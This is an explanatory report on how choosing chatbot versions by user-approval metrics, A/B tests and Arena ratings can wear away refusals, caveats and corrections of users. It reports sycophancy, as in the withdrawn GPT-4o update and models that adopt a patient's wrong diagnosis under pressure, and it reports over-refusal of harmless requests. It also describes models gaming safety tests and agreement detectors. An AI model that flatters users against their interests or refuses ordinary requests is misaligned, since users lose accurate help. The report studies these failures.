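# How selecting chatbot versions by product metrics affects refusals, caveats and pushback

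## How chatbot versions are chosen, and which behaviours cost users something

Companies that run AI chatbots often make several candidate versions of an update and release only one. The candidates may differ in their training, or only in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Companies usually choose partly by product metrics, which measure how users respond. These include the share of answers that get a thumbs-up, the share of side-by-side comparisons a version wins (its win rate), and the share of users who come back after a set time (retention). Makers of websites and apps have worked this way for years. It raises a particular worry with chatbots because some of the ways they protect people are unwelcome at the time, such as refusing a request, adding a warning or contradicting the user. If users penalise such answers and companies release the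 versions that score best, the protection could shrink without anyone deciding to remove it. Evidence that users penalise these answers does not by itself show that the penalty has changed which versions companies release.

Suppose a man with a cough, a runny nose and a slight fever thinks he needs antibiotics, and he asks two candidate versions of a chatbot. Candidate A says he doesn't need them and recommends rest, fluids and, if the fever rises, paracetamol. Candidate B recommends rest, fluids and five days of antibiotics. A is right, since antibiotics act on bacteria and colds are viral. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) reports a test of similar choices. In it, 100 people on a campus in Bangalore read pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache, and said whose advice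 they would accept. Most preferred the chatbot that offered the drugs local doctors tend to give over the one that followed clinical guidelines. If those people rated A and B, B would very likely get more thumbs-ups.

In those transcripts, the correct chatbot left out antibiotics without explaining why. When the researchers added a sentence explaining that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, the preferences of 100 new participants moved towards the correct advice. So how much correct advice counts against a chatbot depends partly on how the chatbot presents it. The participants were also reading screenshots about an imaginary patient, so their preferences may differ from those of people who are ill and want a prescription.

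Candidate B is plausible. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had language models play a clinician whose patient believed a mistaken diagnosis. After three turns of pressure, the models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of cases. When the mistaken diagnosis closely resembled the true one, even the two best models switched in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations.

### From training to release

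OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of how a company chooses which candidate version to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote it after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to flatter and agree with users too much.

OpenAI starts an update with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. It fine-tunes the model on example answers and then runs reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. Staff test many small adjustments to this process separately, then merge the promising ones into a single candidate. Adjustments that looked fine individually can have unwanted effects when combined,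 and OpenAI suspects this happened with the withdrawn update.

Offline evaluations then test the candidate on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talk to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the offline evaluations miss. Safety evaluations can stop a launch. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, the company gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and decides whether to release it to everyone.

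As of May 2025 these checks did not guard all protective behaviours equally. The blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so a candidate that had stopped refusing plainly dangerous requests would probably have failed one. A candidate that had stopped telling users they were wrong had no such test to fail. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or of the user's own interests, and depended largely on its hands-on testers to notice it. (It has since undertaken to let behavioural problems block a launch as well.)

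### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, the company assigns users to versions at random and compares the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they get, so a difference in the metric larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns among the things it looks at. Over two weeks in November 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, moved a growing share of live traffic to early builds of a new model. In blind comparisons collected during that period, users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025).

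Large A/B tests can detect small differences. With 100,000 users in each group and about half of them giving a thumbs-up, chance alone moves the gap between groups by roughly 0.2 percentage points, so the test will usually detect a true gap of half a point. But the metric averages over everything users do, so a warning that appears in one conversation in a hundred and lowers approval there by 20 points shifts the average by only 0.2 points. A test of that size could easily miss it. A slightly more agreeable tone in every conversation is much easier to detect, so a single A/B test is likely to influence tone more than rare refusals.

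Users give thumbs and side-by-side votes within moments of seeing an answer. Retention is measured over days or weeks, so it has a better chance of reflecting whether the answer turned out to be any good. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes roughly this argument for retention. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, and it treats their returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. The man with the cold is a difficult case for this argument because colds clear up by themselves. He will recover while taking B's antibiotics and may well come back grateful.

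### How a preference arena turns votes into ratings

Companies can also get votes from outside their own products. The best-known preference arena is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any question, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

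Simply averaging each model's wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every chatbot one score and assumes that the scores fix the odds of every match. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The odds multiply, so if A beats B two times to one and B beats C three times to one, A should beat C six times to one, even if voters have never compared the two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists conditions the method needs, including unbiased sampling of matches and a chain of matches linking every chatbot to every other. LMArena's published leaderboard code still uses Bradley-Terry.

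The leaderboard stretches these scores so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A gap of 100 points means the higher model wins about 64% of the votes between the two, and a gap of 200 means it wins 76%. xAI's 64.78% corresponds to a gap of about 106 points. The 31-point lead that xAI reported over its nearest outside rival on the public leaderboard corresponds to about 54% of votes, a much narrower lead than first place might suggest.

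Arenas rank released models, but developers can also use them to choose which version to release. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets a developer enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the developer withdraws it first, and shares the results privately. For a model that wins about half its matches, 1,000 votes are enough to estimate its rating to within roughly 20 points.

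Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. A version predicted to win 70% of votes, for example, won 76%. A smaller, newer set of votes showed the same pattern, but too weakly to be conclusive on its own. Their explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Candidates for the same release are near-copies, so if two of them differ mainly in how often they correct the user, that difference may decide the vote.

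Arena also adjusts its ratings for style, because voters like long and heavily formatted answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which copied Arena's method, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. Arena's adjustment covers length, headers, lists and bold type, but not whether an answer agreed with the voter or declined the request, so any advantage from agreement stays in the rating.

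### Training on feedback and choosing by it

A company can use user feedback to train a chatbot or to choose among finished candidates. In training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or votes become a reward signal, often through a reward model (a second model that predicts how highly an answer will score), and training adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Choosing can only favour differences that already exist among the candidates, whereas training can produce behaviour that none of them had. If training on user ratings made a model sycophantic, the company should therefore change the reward, but if a sycophantic candidate won an A/B test, it should change the rule for launching.

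Real cases often mix training on user feedback with selection between versions. For the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal, then launched the result partly because users in the A/B test liked it. Arena gives developers of unreleased models scores they can use to choose among variants, and also shares conversation data to help them improve the models. The second round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to training alone. Ten AI agents, each of which had already trained a chatbot, received the votes on their own chatbot and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten then closed some of the gap to a reference model in users' ratings, but each agent still chose which saved version to submit. People outside a company see only the released model, so they often cannot tell how much training and selection each contributed.

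### Refusals, caveats and pushback

In this report, a costly safety behaviour is one that protects the user or someone else but has an immediate downside for the user. The main ones are refusals, caveats and pushback, which differ in who bears the downside and who benefits.

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a task. The judging scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) runs from a direct answer, through partial help with a safe alternative and a flat "can't", to a response that also refuses harmless related requests and scolds the user. The user loses some or all of the answer. When the request is dangerous, refusing often protects someone else whom the user might have harmed, but that person doesn't rate the response. Sometimes refusing benefits the user, as when someone in a crisis asks about methods of self-harm, though a rating given in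 that moment is unlikely to reflect the benefit.

A caveat is a warning, disclaimer or statement of uncertainty attached to an answer. It takes a little of every reader's time and slightly lowers their confidence, but helps only the few readers for whom the answer is wrong or whose situation is unusual. The company may also benefit if the warning protects it from blame. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

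Pushback means disagreeing with the user, correcting a false belief or questioning a plan. It hurts the user's pride a little and perhaps means giving up a plan they liked. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and found that the version told to put accuracy first stayed truthful under pressure in 81.9% of cases, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions. People who used the accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying.

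Pushback often benefits users only after they have rated the chatbot, or benefits someone else. Needless antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, and Raghunath and colleagues cite estimates that resistance directly causes more than a million deaths a year, but hardly any of that harm falls on the man with the cold. Even when the harm falls on the user, a delay can hide it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of people offered a choice picked the sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. Yet participants assigned to a sycophantic chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Some pushback helps immediately. A programmer whose code fails wants to hear about the bug, and a metric that rewards working code will reward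 the correction.

### When fewer refusals are an improvement

Many refusals protect nobody because the request was harmless. These over-refusals usually happen because the request looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but could be misread as a question about killing a snake. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken questions, one model refused 48.8% of harmless queries that seemed harmful.

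Companies have reason to cut such refusals, and users are right to complain about them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats after users had called the previous model overcautious and preachy. When asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, the older model began by saying that it could not help anyone hit a real target at long range. The newer one asked about the bow and arrow and started on the physics. Askell and Carlsmith argue that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", because failing to help nearly always leaves someone worse off.

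A lower refusal rate can be good or bad, depending on which requests the model stops refusing. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and refuses 60, of which 18 are dangerous and 42 harmless. Its successor refuses only 30 of the 1,000. If those are the same 18 dangerous requests and 12 harmless ones, the successor is clearly better. If they are 5 dangerous requests and 25 harmless ones, it is more convenient for innocent users but also much more useful to dangerous ones. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring both over-refusal (how often the model refuses harmless requests) and under-refusal (how often it fails to refuse harmful ones). A thumbs-up count measures neither, and it would probably rise in both cases because the people making the 980 harmless requests get more answers either way.

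## Theory: what selecting on one score does to behaviour it does not measure

A company can change how often its chatbot disagrees with users without measuring disagreement. If candidate versions that disagree less tend to score higher on the product metric, the top scorer will usually disagree less than the average candidate. The size of this difference depends on how strongly disagreement correlates with the metric, how much disagreement varies among the candidates, and how many candidates there are.

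### The selection formula

Suppose a team has n candidates for a release. Each has a metric score and a pushback rate, the share of mistaken users it corrects. Let r be the correlation between the two across candidates, and s the standard deviation of the pushback rate. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, each candidate's pushback rate breaks down as

pushback rate = average rate + r × s × (metric score, in standard deviations above average) + remainder.

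The remainder has nothing to do with the metric, so a team choosing by the metric picks it blindly, and over many releases the winners' remainders average zero. That leaves the middle term. The best of n candidates scores, on average, E(n) standard deviations above the mean, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with a candidate picked at random, the winner therefore differs by

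expected change in pushback = r × s × E(n).

In *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, Pham (2020) uses this result to speed up database searches and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. E(n) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen, so each doubling adds a little less than the one before.

In an invented example, eight candidates correct mistaken users 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and pushback has a correlation of −0.4 with the metric. The expected change is −0.4 × 5 × 1.42, a loss of about 2.8 points, so the winner corrects about 57% of mistaken users on average. Individual winners vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, and roughly one in four pushes back more than the average candidate. A single release is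 therefore weak evidence about whether selection affects pushback.

Five such releases would lower the rate by about 14 points, to 46%. This assumes that each round of candidates starts from the last winner's level, that r and s stay the same, and that nobody notices and repairs the loss. The first assumption matters most. If the team trains every round of candidates afresh from the same recipe, the loss stays at 2.8 points however many releases there are. If half of each loss carries over to the next round, the total after five releases is about 5.5 points. The correlation could also change, since users might come to find a chatbot that agrees with everything useless or irritating.

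A company could estimate r from its past A/B tests by checking whether the changes that reduced pushback also raised the metric. Noise in the metric weakens selection because some versions win by luck. If half the variation in measured scores is noise, the correlation in the example shrinks from −0.4 to −0.28 and the loss from 2.8 points to 2.0. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) uses the same theory to study ranking by noisy estimates. Noise can also make the estimated correlation stronger than the true one, because the same users supply both numbers and a chance difference between the groups can move both. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows this happening across 96 comparisons of a short-term and a long-term metric, and gives a correction that Netflix uses.

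The formula also applies to unwanted behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests. Harmless requests far outnumber dangerous ones, so a user metric probably has a much stronger link with over-refusals than with justified refusals, and selection would mostly remove over-refusals. Justified refusals could still fall if the candidates that refuse fewer harmless requests also refuse fewer dangerous ones. For example, if the metric has a correlation of −0.4 with over-refusals, over-refusals have a correlation of 0.7 with justified refusals, and the metric has no other link with justified refusals, then the metric has a correlation of −0.28 with justified refusals. With the same spread and number of candidates, justified refusals fall by 2 points in the released version as a side effect of a useful drop in over-refusals.

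### Repeated A/B tests as evolution

Companies often run A/B tests, many of which compare one new version with the current one. An update meant to change one behaviour can easily change others, since even a line added to the system prompt for an unusual case affects how the model handles every request. If a company keeps only the updates that raise retention, the process resembles evolution, in that updates supply variation, as mutations do, and the test selects among them. Some updates will raise retention by making the chatbot more useful, but others might do so by making it agree with users, end each answer by suggesting the next question, or never admit ignorance.

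Some evidence suggests that agreeable answers and retention go together. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports results from simulated conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree with them achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that came from using a much broader score.

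However, each A/B test supplies very little selection. Its yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, whereas choosing one candidate out of eight takes three bits. This gives good reason to doubt that A/B testing alone has shaped chatbots much so far. Updates also differ from mutations because developers aim them at particular goals and can reverse bad ones, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update.

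A result from ordinary product testing helps to put numbers on this. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out what happens to one measure when a company launches every change that significantly improves another. Netflix, where Chou works, uses the method to choose better decision metrics, but the formula covers unwanted side effects too. For pushback, the expected change per test is

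r × s × √k × φ(z × √(1 − k)),

where k is the share of the variation in measured effects that is real, z is the threshold for significance, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and s is now the spread of the updates' effects on pushback. Keep r at −0.4 and s at 5 points. If the company measures the metric perfectly and launches every improvement, each test costs 0.8 points of pushback on average, counting the tests that end without a launch. If half the variation is noise and the company uses a 5% significance threshold, the cost is 0.3 points, and it would take about fifty tests to lose the 14 points that five best-of-eight releases lost. Small updates rarely change pushback by anything like 5 points, though. With a spread of 1 point, the fifty tests would cost about 3 points in total.

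Retention is an especially weak selector. Chou notes that the vast majority of changes to digital products affect retention too little for anything but a very large experiment to detect, so companies turn to more sensitive proxies such as engagement. The effect on pushback then depends on how the proxy correlates with it. If a company uses the test only to block the worst tenth of updates, and the test measures perfectly, the loss in the first example falls from 0.8 points per test to about 0.35.

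### When the top scorers differ from the rest

The selection formula assumes a straight-line relationship between the behaviour and the score. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove results that do not need this assumption. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to score highly on a reward model learned from people's preferences. The paper's simplest case is best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest.

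Suppose the user has expressed a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. Then

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

An answer whose score is at percentile U, written as a fraction, wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so best-of-N returns such an answer N × U^(N−1) times as often as the model would by itself. With N = 8, that is 3.8 times as often for an answer at the 90th percentile and a sixteenth as often for a median answer. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers are over-represented near the top. The same proof holds for candidate versions, provided they are independent draws from one pool. If the behaviour and the score are jointly normal, the expected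 change in the behaviour is r × s × E(n), where r is their correlation, s is the standard deviation of the behaviour, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

The theorem is most informative when the type of answer that scores worse on average also includes the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake. Most of these are weak and make up the bottom 30% of answers by score, but some are warm and fluent enough to make up the top 10%. The remaining answers correct the mistake and score better on average. Keeping the higher-scoring of two answers cuts the rate of agreement from 40% to 28%, but keeping the best of eight raises it to 57%, and the best of sixteen to 81%. A company that saw sycophancy fall after a little selection could therefore be wrong to conclude that more selection would be safe.

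Shapira and colleagues find a similar condition for training. If R is the reward and β is how hard training pushes towards it, the change in agreement is

Cov(A, e^(βR)) / (average of e^(βR)),

with both quantities calculated over the original model's answers. When β is small, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When β is large, a few exceptional answers can dominate, as in the best-of-sixteen case. If corrections hold the top of the range, optimisation reduces sycophancy. If the covariance is zero, it leaves the rate unchanged, and this includes the case of a model that always corrects a given mistake, since there are then no agreeing answers to favour.

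A reward model can favour correction even when people choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in most of their votes. The paper shows that an ideal reward model of the usual Bradley-Terry kind favours agreement on average only if the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing answer is positive. This average gives lopsided results extra weight. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten but only 2% in the tenth. It wins 54% overall, but the reward model would on average score corrections higher, because the strong preference for correction in the tenth comparison outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

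To see how common a tilt towards agreement is, the researchers took factual questions with a user's mistake added, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. So these reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and whether optimising for them makes a chatbot more sycophantic overall will depend on which prompts it receives. (Whether human preference data cause the tilt is a question for experiments.)

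The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. This penalty is zero if the reward already favours correction. The remedy preserves the original rate of agreement, so a model that started out sycophantic would stay that way. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing.

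A company choosing between versions could do something similar by adding a bonus for pushback to the metric. In the invented example with eight candidates, a bonus of 0.08 standard deviations of the metric for each point of pushback makes the combined score uncorrelated with pushback, so selection is no longer expected to reduce pushback. The winner's expected lead on the original metric falls by about 8%, from 1.42 standard deviations to 1.30.

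### Attributes left out of the objective

A best-of-eight choice is a small amount of optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the other extreme, where a system pursues an incomplete objective as far as it can. In their model, people always want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum, because the system could still convert any amount above the minimum into more of the attributes that the objective includes.

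Their illustration is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can go below zero and the feed starts in the best possible state, with 5 of each and a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement will push both to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while overall value falls from 20 to 14.1.

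Reaching the minimum needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. For overall value to fall without limit, the theorem requires that some omitted attribute can fall very far, and that moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can meet the second condition. The first gains in approval may be worth a little lost honesty, but later gains are worth less and come with greater losses.

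Some of these assumptions fit chatbots badly. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, called it unjustified to assume that value strictly increases with every attribute. The objection is fair for refusals and caveats, since a chatbot can easily have too many of either, though defining the attribute as "refuses when it should" could fix this. The 2020 meta-review also records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. Approval and pushback don't always compete, as when a programmer is glad to hear about a bug. Companies also choose among a few candidates and change their metrics as they go, so they stop well short of the limit. I would take the theorem as a warning about which way behaviour moves under sustained pressure, and use the selection formula to judge how far one release is likely to move it.

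### Why rare harms barely move an average

A large A/B test can easily miss the effect of a warning that appears in one conversation in a hundred, and serious harms are often much rarer. Suppose the current version of a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a dangerous symptom in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a candidate version does so in 2 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, the candidate would give a thousand more wrong reassurances every day. Even if all of those users recognised the danger at once, and their approval fell from the usual 50% to zero, average approval would drop by only 0.005 percentage points.

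The standard formula for sample size, which Chou gives, shows how hard this drop is to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in an average, each group needs

(z + 0.84)² × 2 × variance / d².

With a one-sided 5% threshold (z = 1.645), that comes to about 1.2 billion rated conversations per group. If the company had a perfect detector for false reassurance and counted the cases directly, it would need only about 185,000. An offline test made of prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour could be much smaller still. If the two versions gave false reassurance on 10% and 20% of such prompts, about 150 prompts for each would be enough. In practice, many users would be pleased to hear that nothing was wrong, so the metric might even move slightly in the candidate's favour.

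Users' behaviour can distort the average further. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that an A/B test scores each version on the requests its own users choose to send, which are influenced by the version's earlier answers. In Li's invented example, two models help with emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on only 30%. The new model writes routine emails so well that most of its users go on to try something harder, which lowers its overall success rate to 81%, against 87% for the old one. An A/B test would therefore favour the old model, although it is no better at either kind of email.

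The same mechanism could conceal a change in safety behaviour. People may stop asking medical questions if a chatbot handles them badly, which removes its worst conversations from the average. An overly cautious chatbot could benefit in the same way, because users who give up on a topic no longer run into its refusals. Li recommends reporting which kinds of request each version received and how it did on each. For rare harms, a company would still need many requests of the relevant kind, or an offline test that supplies them.

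### What a minimum standard changes

A company can also require every candidate to pass a safety test before it compares their metrics. Suppose that, in the example with eight candidates, a candidate must correct at least 50% of mistaken users to pass. Nearly all the candidates pass at first, so the first release still loses about 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 without the test. As the average approaches 50%, the test has more effect because more of the low-pushback candidates fail. After five releases the average is in the mid-50s, compared with 46% without the test, and it then roughly levels off. The test therefore prevents a collapse, but by then the average has lost much of its margin above 50%.

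Requiring each candidate to be no worse than the current version protects more. Product teams call a measure with this rule a guardrail metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system holds every omitted attribute constant and its objective correctly values the rest, any gain in the objective is a gain in overall value. But real guardrails have to allow for measurement error. If the rule tolerates a drop of 1 point per release because the test can't reliably detect anything smaller, five releases can lose a total of 5 points without breaking the rule. Comparing each candidate with a fixed early version, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this accumulated loss.

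Neither rule directly protects behaviour outside the test. Suppose the test covers corrections of factual errors but not the questioning of risky plans, and that both have a correlation of −0.4 with the metric and a spread of 5 points. If the company holds factual correction exactly constant and the two behaviours have a correlation of 0.5, the expected loss in questioning falls from 2.8 points to about 1.6, because protecting one partly protects the other. If they are unrelated, the loss rises slightly, to 3.1 points, because the company can no longer gain approval by giving up factual correction, and selection therefore more strongly reduces other behaviour that users dislike.

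The test can also lose its value as developers work to pass it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, treats safety metrics as vulnerable to this in the same way as reward signals. A developer who tunes each candidate until it corrects the mistakes in a fixed set of prompts may end up with a model that corrects those mistakes and few others. Prompts the developers haven't seen and occasional checks on real conversations would help reveal this.

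## User votes and ratings: how refusals, caveats and pushback score

How far selection changes a behaviour depends largely on how users rate it. For refusals and caveats, the most detailed public evidence comes from votes on Arena. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses the 49,938 comparisons, out of 57,477, in which the visitor asked one question and then voted. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

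Pasch sorts answers into five types: ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical caveats, technical caveats and normal answers. (Pasch calls caveats "disclaimers".) A refusal or caveat is ethical if the model cites law, morality or safety, and technical if it cites something it doesn't know or can't do. For example, a model gives an ethical refusal when it says it can't help someone hack a computer, and adds an ethical caveat when it says it doesn't encourage gambling before giving a betting formula. Saying it can't look up today's gold price is a technical refusal, and guessing at a football line-up with a warning that it can't be sure is an answer with a technical caveat.

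Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier chose the right type for 88% of the answers held back from training, which is good for five categories. But only about 100 of the hand-labelled answers had ethical caveats, and the test would have contained about 20 of those, so the results for ethical caveats are the least certain.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate against a normal answer |
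|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters dislike refusals, and they dislike ethical ones most. An ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, even after Pasch adjusts for which models were competing, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the wording of the question.

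Voters penalized ethical caveats much less than ethical refusals. Overall, answers with ethical caveats won 38% of votes and normal answers won 36%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 1,235 such answers. But answers with caveats also had easier opponents, because a question that draws an ethical caveat from one model often draws a refusal from the other. Against normal answers they won only 27%, and after the same adjustments the penalty was about 7 points. A developer who turned refusals into answers with caveats would therefore avoid most of the penalty. That is fine for the betting formula, but not for instructions that are dangerous with or without a warning.

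Technical caveats did worse, losing about 10 points after adjustment. These include statements of uncertainty, which help a reader judge when to check an answer. Technical refusals raise a similar problem. A model without live data must either refuse to give the gold price or make one up, and a voter who doesn't check might prefer the invented price.

### When voters forgive a refusal

Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, which would roughly double the usual 8%. However, the standard deviation appears to be that of all answers, and refusals are usually short, so this means a much longer refusal than normal. Refusals worded more like the question also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Pasch recommends explaining the refusal and offering alternatives, which is reasonable advice, although length and similarity are crude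 measures of whether a refusal does either.

How refusals scored also depended on what the user asked for. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate and requests for help with crimes. The filter flagged only 30% of them. Refusals of unflagged prompts, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, won 7% of votes and lost 55%. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Refusals of prompts that the filter marked as illicit won 15% and lost 34%, so even these lost more than twice as often as they won.

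A good reason for refusing does little to help a chatbot's score, perhaps because the person voting is the one who made the illicit request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a separate user study, found that the way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people judged the response, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%.

### What refusals cost in rating points

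These penalties are large for each refusal, but refusals are uncommon. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores 0.36 + 0.31/2 = 0.515 on average, and an ethical refusal scores 0.08 + 0.41/2 = 0.285. Suppose a model refuses 2.66% of prompts on ethical grounds, the average in Pasch's data, and its developer replaces every such refusal with a normal answer. Its average score rises by

0.0266 × (0.515 − 0.285) ≈ 0.006,

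or 0.6 percentage points. Between evenly matched models, one rating point is worth about 0.0014 of score, so the model gains roughly 4 rating points. Pasch's adjusted figures would put the gain at about 6.

That is well below what a developer could detect with 1,000 votes on each variant, which give a margin of error of about 20 points. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 25 times as many votes. On the prompts that models refuse, however, the same difference in score amounts to about 170 rating points. A company whose users send many risky prompts, such as a role-play app's developer, would face much more of this pressure than one whose users mostly want help with spreadsheets.

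Most of the gain also comes from prompts that the filter did not flag. By the same calculation, answering the unflagged prompts adds about 3 rating points and answering the flagged ones about 1. A developer could therefore get most of the rating gain by cutting refusals of harmless requests. The filter is only a rough guide to harm, since someone with a dangerous plan can ask a seemingly innocent question, but votes seem mainly to discourage over-refusal.

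Refusing could lose a model more votes as other models refuse less. Ethical refusals won 8% of all their comparisons but only 4% of those against normal answers, because they did better against other refusals and caveats. The first developer to stop refusing a kind of request wins votes from all the others, until the last one still refusing loses to nearly everyone. The 4-point estimate leaves out this effect because it treats the other models' behaviour as fixed.

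Technical caveats lower a model's rating by 2 to 4 points, according to the same method. Each one lowers the rating less than an ethical refusal does, but technical caveats are twice as common. Removing all four types of refusal and caveat would raise the rating by 10 to 15 points, enough to increase the model's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51% or 52%. Ordinary differences in quality and style between models can easily have a larger effect.

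A company that compares candidates using another AI model instead of user votes would see a smaller penalty for ethical refusals. Given the same pairs of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose ethical refusals 31% of the time and Meta's Llama 3 70B chose them 27% of the time, against 8% for human voters. This is partly because the AI judges declared fewer ties. With ties counted as half a win, the gap between a normal answer and an ethical refusal was 0.23 for people, 0.17 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as human voters did, so it was more lenient only towards ethical ones. Its own safety training may have led it to favour them. Replacing user votes with an AI judge would then protect refusals, including those that should be removed.

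### Whether users leave after a refusal

Voters may have changed since Pasch's data was collected. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes rising standards among voters, based on repeated Arena votes on fixed model versions. The newest evidence on refusals comes from chat logs instead of votes and measures whether people continue the conversation.

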